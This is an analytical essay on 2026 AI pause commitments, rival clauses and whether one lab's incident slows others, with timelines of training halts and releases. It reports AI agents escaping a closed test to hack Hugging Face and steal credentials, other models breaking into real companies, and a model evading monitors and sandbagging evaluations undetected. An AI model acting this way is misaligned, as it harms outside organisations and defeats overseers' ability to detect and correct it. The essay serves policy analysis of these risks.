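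OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When told to, the model sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks while evading the monitors, and it could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall, but monitoring is one of the protections the company relied on when it judged the release safe.

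The two days between the designation and the release don't show that OpenAI breached its framework, although the timing looks alarming. The framework allows the company to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI had been preparing safeguards for weeks. It also released the model in stages and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

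OpenAI therefore kept its promise on a lenient reading, but outsiders can't verify that it met the strict one. It didn't invoke the rival clause in any of its three posts on Astra, so the episode tested its commitment to halt but not the clause. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and the framework didn't clearly require that pause. A developer may therefore be willing to stop in more or fewer cases than its written policy requires.

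OpenAI later described a fuller procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), which lists pausing internal training and holding back models among the ways the company controls its pace. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee may oversee them.

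### Should the promise depend on rivals?

Anthropic makes the main argument for a rival clause, which is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that readers could easily take the old text as a commitment to stop unilaterally, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and hopes other companies will make similar changes.

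A related argument is that pausing is worthwhile only while a developer has a lead. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C are 6, 9 and 12 months from the danger level, and A needs 8 months for its repair. Under an unconditional promise, A stops for all 8 months. Under a promise like Anthropic's first one, A may resume in month 3, once it has lost its lead. Without the repair, its model would then reach the danger level in month 9, at the same time as B's. The first crossing comes no earlier than if A had stayed stopped, and if A can continue the repair at full speed alongside its other work, it still finishes the repair in month 8.

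The clause can still cause harm in this example. Anthropic's promise lapses when the lead is no longer significant, which may be well before it reaches zero. If A resumes with a month of its lead left, its unrepaired model crosses in month 8, and the delay is a month shorter. If the repair takes 10 months, two flawed models instead of one cross in month 9. That is worse if each model adds its own danger, as in Gan's contest between three labs.

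The most important objection for a single company is that the promise lapses when the race is close. The two leading American developers are only about seven weeks apart, so a clause that requires a clear lead would seldom oblige either of them to stop. Defenders can reply that a pause achieves least in close races anyway. Both points are correct, so the clause can be sensible for the company and still leave everyone else unprotected.

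Critics can also object that any developer could invoke the clause. Anthropic's argument assumes that whoever takes the lead would be less careful than Anthropic. Each developer may sincerely believe the same about its own rivals, and the most careful one could be right, but they can't all be. The people judging the rivals also work for a company that would lose money and position by stopping.

Suppose two developers are equally careful and equally advanced, and each promises to stop if it has strong evidence that the other has strong protections. If each can show the other what it is doing, both promises take effect. If neither can, both continue, and each correctly believes that the other hasn't stopped. With the same companies and the same promises, the outcome depends only on what the companies can verify. Anthropic makes a similar but more hopeful point, writing that such commitments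 may help avoid a race to the bottom if developers invest in visible demonstrations of safety.

OpenAI's clause requires safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, so one very careless developer can lower the minimum for every company with such a clause. OpenAI must also judge that its change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but several companies could each meet that condition while their combined changes increased the risk meaningfully. If five developers each added two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and each considered two points negligible, the total risk would rise by ten points.

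Anthropic's unconditional promise lasted less than two and a half years, and the company withdrew it before reporting that it had reached the point where it would have to stop training. A narrower promise that a developer keeps might do more good than a broad one that it rewrites as the time to act on it approaches, but nobody can yet say whether the narrower promises will last longer.

### Matching the promise to the lead

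Greenblatt estimates the time available for safety work under four plans, sorted by the political will to slow down. These estimates show how much each kind of promise can achieve.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
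| D | A small group of staff, at a company that is mostly unwilling | Little or none |

Anthropic's 2023 promise went beyond Plan C because it was not limited by the company's lead. The current version resembles Plan C while Anthropic is clearly ahead. Once that lead is gone, the company is free to act as in Plan D, though it must still publish its reasoning. Even Plan C assumes a lead of at least two months, slightly more than the gap between the leading American companies. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry need something like Plan A or B, and the company writes that the best way to apply them would probably be through third parties with authority over all frontier developers.

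Under an older promise, the follower would stop instead of the leader. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

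In the example, a promise of this kind from B would extend the deadline more than anything A could do by itself. If B stopped when A did and helped with the repair, the next unrepaired model would be C's, in month 12 instead of month 9. But B would have to accept that A is the more deserving project, just after A had disclosed that its best model was misaligned. B would also be giving up a race it was about to lead.

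## Does a warning slow every developer or only the one that saw it?

A rival can pause without having promised to. In the example with developers A, B and C, A's discovery of a flaw might alarm B enough that B pauses too, which would move the deadline from month 9 to month 12. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would make developers slow down. If the industry is in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, a sceptic would expect such a warning to alarm every company while each waits for the others to stop. The incidents of 2026 allow a first check of that prediction.

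For a warning shot at one company to slow another, four conditions have to hold:

1. The rival learns what happened, early enough and in enough detail to use it.
2. It believes that its own models have the same flaw.
3. It can't dismiss the incident as a configuration error, meaning a badly set up test.
4. It expects acting on the warning to cost less than ignoring it.

A warning should lead other developers to inspect their models much more readily than to pause, because how much a company will pay to act depends on how likely it thinks it is to have the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with the flaw will lose $10 billion if it does nothing, and that a pause to remove the flaw costs $4 billion. A company that has watched its own model misbehave knows it has the flaw, so it pauses. A rival that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose $3 billion by ignoring the warning,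 which is less than the cost of a pause, so it carries on. If the rival could find out for certain by spending $10 million on a review of its own test records, the review would be worthwhile at any chance above about one in 600, because finding the flaw and pausing would save it $6 billion.

### The incidents of 2026

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's closed test in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. They attacked Hugging Face because it might hold models and data that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke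 into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

Anthropic found that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. All three models mistook the systems for part of a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

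Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three companies. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the model had looked up public information and guessed the login details of websites it took to be part of a test. The Slovenian news site 24ur reports the statement in *Umetna inteligenca Gemini vdrla v tri podjetja*. Meta said that its models had hacked real-world systems in tests before release, but much less is known about that case. In June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

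| Developer and incident | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Began July 11 | July 21 | 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April to July | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, access to Medicare | June | September | About 3 months |
| Meta, real-world systems | Unknown | Between July 21 and August 18 | Unknown |

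### Did rivals learn of it in time?

In the two best-documented cases, the delays that look like secrecy were mostly time when the companies had not yet worked out what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, still unaware that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. It told the public the next day.

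Anthropic disclosed its incidents six days after identifying them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three breached organisations hadn't noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. It is unclear when Google discovered its own incident, so its four-month delay could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

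Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach. If so, OpenAI's record is less flattering, because a rival could have had an earlier warning. However, OpenAI evidently didn't grasp how serious the signs were.

Whether a delayed warning still helps a rival depends on how close the rival is. Suppose a flaw appears at a certain level of capability and a rival is 49 days from reaching it. A warning that takes 10 days to arrive leaves the rival 39 days to prepare, while one that takes four months arrives about ten weeks after the rival's own model has passed that level. Among the leading American companies, then, the Hugging Face disclosure came early enough to be useful, but Google's would have come too late.

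A rival can know that an attack has happened without knowing what to look for in its own models. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, such as how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, and the company promised a technical report once its review was complete. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research were independently assessing what the agents had done. The technical report was out by August 26, 46 days after the attack began, which would have left a rival seven weeks behind OpenAI three days to act on it.

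### A shared flaw or a badly set up test?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If he is right, a warning at one lab concerns them all. The incidents are better evidence of this, because separately trained models from four companies all broke into systems their developers had not meant them to access.

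ABC News points out that OpenAI's July attack was the only case reported by mid-August in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, the developer had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic attributed its models' access to a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

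That explanation may account for how the model reached a real company, and closing the connection takes days and requires no retraining. But that fix wouldn't teach the model to check whether its target is real before attacking it. The break-ins still count as misalignment, since neither Anthropic nor Google intended them. However, a model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one is less alarming than one that breaks out of a closed test to improve its score.

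Neither company attributed the incidents entirely to the test set-up. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, said they underlined the importance of training capable models to act responsibly. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also temporarily halted some training, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. A competitor that wasn't involved can more easily dismiss the warning by assuming that its own tests are properly sealed.

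Companies can also agree on what happened but draw opposite conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". His company had stopped the attack with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A Chinese developer of open-weight models could see the July attack as a reason to release more of them.

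### What does acting on a warning cost?

The main drawback of pausing is falling behind, which people who worry about China consider very serious. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". If falling behind matters that much, no warning short of a catastrophe could justify a pause.

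In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could risk slowing down. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian argues that anxiety about the US lead comes less from measured capability, on which Chinese models have consistently trailed, than from a broader impression that China is catching up. If so, even a wider lead wouldn't make a government or company feel safe acting on a warning.

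OpenAI wrote on November 30 that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also said that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, so it can't tell how far behind them a pause will put it.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for slowing down in November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced it would delay a training run, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had just gone public, but it counts against the idea that shareholders always force a developer to ignore warnings.

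### What each developer slowed, and why

| Developer | Own incident disclosed? | What it reportedly slowed | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Some training in August; training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Its own July attack and stronger safeguards; safety and security work in September |
| Anthropic | Yes | Hacking tests in July, then some training; a pre-training run in November | Its own incidents; no specific incident in November |
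| Meta | Yes | Release of Muse | Safety and security |
| Google | Yes | Release of its flagship Gemini model | Weak performance |
| xAI | None known | Nothing known | None known |
| Chinese developers | None known | Zhipu's release schedule | Shortage of chips |

A company can halt an internal training run without telling anyone, so "nothing known" doesn't mean nothing happened. The table also mixes very different measures. Meta and Google, for example, delayed releases, which is the mildest kind of pause.

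Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has used his company's own delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown. On September 15 he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" and hadn't asked anyone else to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he thinks an industry-wide agreement is unnecessary because each lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

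Zuckerberg argues that customers and courts give labs a reason to work on alignment. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as saying that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Companies whose AI causes harm also face lawsuits. Both incentives are real, but they work poorly for the incidents of 2026. The organisations that the models broke into weren't harmed as customers, and a customer may be happy with an agent that attacks somebody else to finish a task. Liability covers outsiders better, but two of Anthropic's three victims did not know they had grounds to sue.

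The market is an even weaker safeguard against a flaw that stays hidden until a model is very capable. Until the flaw appears, a company that ignores it sells the same product as a careful company and releases it sooner. If the flaw then causes a loss of control, neither customers nor courts can correct the mistake.

Zuckerberg also recommended that labs use most of their computing power for products that serve people rather than for "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. He said Meta had committed to this. Such a commitment could restrain capability research for much longer than a delayed release would, but a company that uses most of its computing power for products can still do a great deal of research with the rest.

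The timing gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's attack prompted Meta's delay. If "several months" means at least three, and the delay had ended by the time Zuckerberg wrote about it, then it began by mid-June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack in late July. Meta may have been responding to its own incident, whose date is unknown, or to no incident at all.

By August, Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources. As far as is known, the delay had nothing to do with caution, but an outsider who knew only the release date might have counted it as a safety pause. In response to its own incident, Google told the three companies and changed its testing procedures,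 which was sensible, took little effort and didn't require it to stop developing anything.

The same report shows how a warning can speed up a rival. In early April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for almost two decades. Later that month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees and urged the company's AI lab to move faster. The capability that worried the public also showed Google how far ahead Anthropic was. A developer that discloses a dangerous capability can't control whether competitors respond to the danger or to its lead.

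Very little is public about how xAI responded to the warnings. A Fortune headline in mid-September described its owner, Elon Musk, as overseeing the company's "biggest expansion yet". But xAI could build data centres while pausing training, so the headline doesn't establish that it carried on as before.

Chinese developers released new models throughout the summer. The Los Angeles Times article *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) counted five in eight weeks, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in early August. These releases are weak evidence of how the companies reacted to the July attack, because the companies must have done most of the work on the models before it.

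A DeepSeek engineer who worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected calls to slow down, saying he did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to keep advanced AI open and affordable. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* attributes this to Nikkei Asia, which also reported that Chinese developers had released 16 models in one month. The engineer is only one person, but other Chinese observers have also questioned the American companies' motives. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and others of copying its models on a large scale, and it sells a closed product that competes with theirs. Chinese developers therefore have a commercial reason to distrust its warnings that AI is dangerous and everyone should slow down, even if those warnings are sincere.

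Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had to delay its releases in the autumn after the United States made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, according to reports collected in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

### Has any developer paused because of a rival's incident alone?

OpenAI's disclosure raised concern at other companies too. Within days, their executives were demanding details and Anthropic was searching its own records. Employees of several companies signed the same petition for a slowdown. By September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had written publicly that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

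However, a company can express concern without acting on it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A pause is harder to fake than a statement of concern because the company gives up working time on its best models.

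No known pause was a response to a rival's incident alone. The closest case is Anthropic's suspension of its hacking tests. In its July 30 disclosure, Anthropic wrote that it had begun a large-scale review of those tests in response to OpenAI's incident, and it encouraged other labs to do the same. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and suspended all such tests that day, but it did so after finding signs that its own models might have had internet access. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have suspended the tests without those signs.

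The sequence fits the earlier calculation that a warning justifies a review long before it justifies a pause. So does the fact that rivals accepted independent evaluators, a less burdensome measure, more readily than a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to place such evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt a similar approach, and Zuckerberg called independent evaluation best practice in the same post in which he rejected a coordinated slowdown.

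Amodei (2026) is more optimistic about how far good practice spreads. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy a responsible company to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he doesn't say whether any of the practices required as big a sacrifice as halting a training run. A pause could still spread this way without frightening anyone, since a rival might copy it to avoid losing its best researchers.

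OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that slowed down because of its own incident. Altman called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training. He also wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". An incident in a company's own systems is better evidence that its models have a flaw than an incident elsewhere. The company also has to deal with the victims, the police and the press, which a competitor reading about the incident can avoid.

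OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents, and all three slowed something for safety reasons. xAI and the Chinese developers have no known incident and no known safety slowdown. Developers may respond only to their own incidents, but at least three other explanations also fit this pattern.

The companies with incidents were also reacting to their rivals' incidents. By the time Anthropic halted some of its training, it knew about OpenAI's attack as well as its own three break-ins. Both may have contributed to the halt, but its leaders learned of them within days of each other, so we can't tell from the timing how much each mattered.

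Another possible explanation is that greater capability causes both the break-ins and the slowdowns. More capable agents are more likely to break into something, and they also give their developer more reason to slow down even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI held back some work on its Astra model in August because tests showed how good the model was at hacking.

Differences in disclosure alone could also produce this pattern. A company that discloses its incidents is likely to disclose its pauses too, while one that discloses neither will appear to have had no incident and no pause. If xAI or Alibaba had suffered a break-in and stopped training for a month without disclosing either, their entries in the table would be the same.

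Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted Anthropic's November delay, which suggests that a company can slow down without an incident of its own. By his account, a rival's incident didn't prompt it either, though it came after months of incidents at every leading American company except xAI. No developer is known to have reviewed its own records after a rival's disclosure, found nothing wrong, and stopped anyway. Such a case would be a clearer test of whether one company's warning slows others.

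Even if warnings don't spread, other developers whose models have the same flaw may each get a warning of their own. In the example with A, B and C, B reaches A's old position in month 3, and its model may start to misbehave then, six months before it reaches the danger level. B could then pause even if it had ignored A's warning. But B would have to notice the misbehavior, which Anthropic at first failed to do.

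## What did rivals do while OpenAI and Anthropic paused?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work between July and November 2026, and their rivals kept releasing new models throughout. No rival has said that it stopped training to match them. The releases are weak evidence for the pessimistic view that rivals keep going when one developer pauses, because the rivals had probably trained most of those models before the pauses began. The release dates would look much the same if the rivals had all slowed down in August.

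### What stopped, and when

OpenAI's first halt of the summer came before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI cut off access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

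After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then approved the remaining work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also stopped RL training on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI has never said when that two-week pause began. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives only its length, and on September 1 OpenAI added that the two weeks came "after" the attack. The company realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and by August 18 it described the pause in the past tense, so the pause must have begun between July 20 and August 4. Many people thought the August announcement marked the start of the pause, but it was already over.

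The largest RL run stayed on hold longer because OpenAI first wanted to test its safeguards in smaller runs and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI called the run "planned" on August 18 but wrote on September 1 that it had "restarted" it on August 28, so it's unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

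OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July attack and the hacking ability of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It told Axios that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the attack. In a statement quoted in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, the company said it expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

The September halt was broader. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal use on October 1. OpenAI didn't disclose the resumption until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders could believe the halt was still on.

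On September 28, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and reports that the company had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's first pause was also partial. On August 31 the company wrote that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. In November Amodei announced a second pause, which delayed the start of pre-training for the next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment.

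According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, Anthropic had told investors about the delay a month earlier, in its share prospectus of October 26. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month" and mentioned protection against theft of the weights.

| What stopped | Start | End | Condition for resuming, or stated problem |
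|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of models for release | Between July 20 and August 4 | Two weeks later | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest RL run | By August 18 | August 28 | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | Security tests, fixes, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
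| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Unknown | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Summer | Several weeks later | Unknown |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November | January at the earliest | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic: general release of some new models | By November 30 | Open | Better detection of misuse |

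For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also bars its staff from using that model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Staff can still use older models for capability research, so the rule slows that research only by as much as the new model would have sped it up.

### The release calendar

The calendar includes the pausing companies' own releases, because each of them is a rival to the other.

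| Date in 2026 | Release | What OpenAI or Anthropic was holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Perhaps OpenAI's RL training |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Some work on Astra, and perhaps RL training |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Some small OpenAI training runs |
| By September 3 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Some small OpenAI training runs |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Some small OpenAI training runs |
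| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | OpenAI's frontier training and evaluation |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), to limited users | OpenAI's frontier training and evaluation |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's next pre-training run |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Anthropic's next pre-training run |

xAI's Grok 4.7, a version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol also came out between August and early October. Neon was the last of four Gemini 4 models that Google released from mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents run by Artificial Analysis. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

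Rivals didn't obviously hurry to exploit OpenAI's 11-day halt in September. OpenAI's competitors made eight of the releases between the start of August and early October, or about 1.3 every 11 days. At least two of them, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, came during the halt, which is close to what chance would give. A fuller list that included minor models would change the count.

### Why the calendar says little

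OpenAI trained Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released the model six days after restarting its largest RL run. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that the August pause would affect later releases and that he still expected a new model soon, according to 刘's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). If the pause had no visible effect on OpenAI's own next release, a reaction to it could hardly be visible in xAI's or Google's releases in the same weeks.

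Anthropic's delay has the same problem. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the month it had planned to start pre-training their successor. Any gap in its releases will come after January, when the successor would otherwise have been further along.

The expected effects are also tiny. Gan's catch-up formula describes a follower that gets 80% of its progress by copying and starts six months behind. If everyone it copies halted for six weeks, the follower would be set back about four days, and an 11-day halt would set it back about six hours. OpenAI halted alone, so its followers could keep learning from Anthropic and Google.

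A rival that wanted to take advantage of a pause would need time too. It would have to buy or rent more chips, hire researchers or move them from other work, and then train a model. A rival that decided in August to speed up might have nothing to release until the following year.

Capability scores are too rough to show how OpenAI's pause affected its position. When Astra came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Willison notes that it also trailed Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis revised the index within days, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the new version. OpenAI could therefore appear to have clearly lost position or not to have lost any, depending on the version used.

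The internal data OpenAI has published don't show a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August, around the time of the pause. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI writes that the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year.

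This could mean that the pause barely affected capability research. It could also mean that researchers ran many small experiments because the large runs were on hold, which OpenAI's August post gives some reason to believe. A quick test and a month of training each count as one experiment. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that the company made no progress, which is what the simple examples with developers A, B and C assume about a pausing developer.

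There is no clean comparison group. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments in the same summer as OpenAI's halts. If both companies slowed down, neither can be used to estimate what the other would have done without a pause. Google and Meta were dealing with their own incidents, and Chinese developers had trouble getting chips.

### What would show a real effect?

The most useful record would be the date when each developer's models, including unreleased ones, first reached a given capability. Researchers could use several months of these dates from before a pause to project each rival's progress, then check whether its actual progress differed after the pause began. The record would need to cover rivals that depend on the pausing developer to different degrees, because if copying matters, a company that trains on that developer's outputs should slow down more than one with its own methods.

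Researchers would also need the start and end dates of each training run and the computing power it used, to tell whether a developer really gave something up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Records of computer use could show whether that happened. Another commenter thinks somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause, which is plausible but doesn't give outsiders a date to plot.

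In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI announced that it would publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes it, with other tests, as a basis for shared standards. But one company's figures can't show how its rivals responded to a pause. A delay in pre-training should be visible in perplexity, while a halt in RL training might leave it almost unchanged.

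OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days in all, which is too short to tell, even with good data, whether frontier capability kept growing. A single model's ECI score is uncertain by about five points either way, which is roughly four months of frontier progress.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its September halt had a "real competitive cost", and in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. It quantified neither. It mentioned the competitive cost while arguing for shared standards, under which rivals would face the same burden, so it had a reason to stress that cost. It also had a reason to play it down, because investors were already unhappy.

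OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to press reports that 刘 collected. Some shareholders had hoped the company would do more to catch up with Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. A company in that position loses more by delaying a product than a company that is comfortably ahead.

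The direct cost of investigating the July attack was small by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the computing for it probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is about five hours of OpenAI's revenue at the second-quarter rate.

In the long run, monitoring may delay OpenAI's research more than the September halt did. OpenAI's 20% estimate covers only the models it monitors, so the overhead is less than 20% of the company's total computing. Suppose monitored work uses 30% of the research computers (an invented figure). The overhead is then 6% of the total. If quadrupling the computers only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, this slows research by about 3%, or 11 days a year, which is about as much research time as OpenAI lost in the September halt.

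Anthropic is mostly giving up time and staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its RL, pre-training and inference teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and that in November it began moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These transfers could slow capability work for longer than the six-week pause.

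Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is almost as long as the seven-week gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on public scores in the spring. Six weeks also brings more progress than it used to. According to WPXI, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

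But Anthropic may not have lost six weeks to OpenAI. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters says that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If that is right, the gap between the two companies barely changed, and the developers that gained were Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. The comparison is rough because OpenAI stopped RL training while Anthropic delayed pre-training, and nobody knows how a lost day of RL training compares with a lost day of pre-training.

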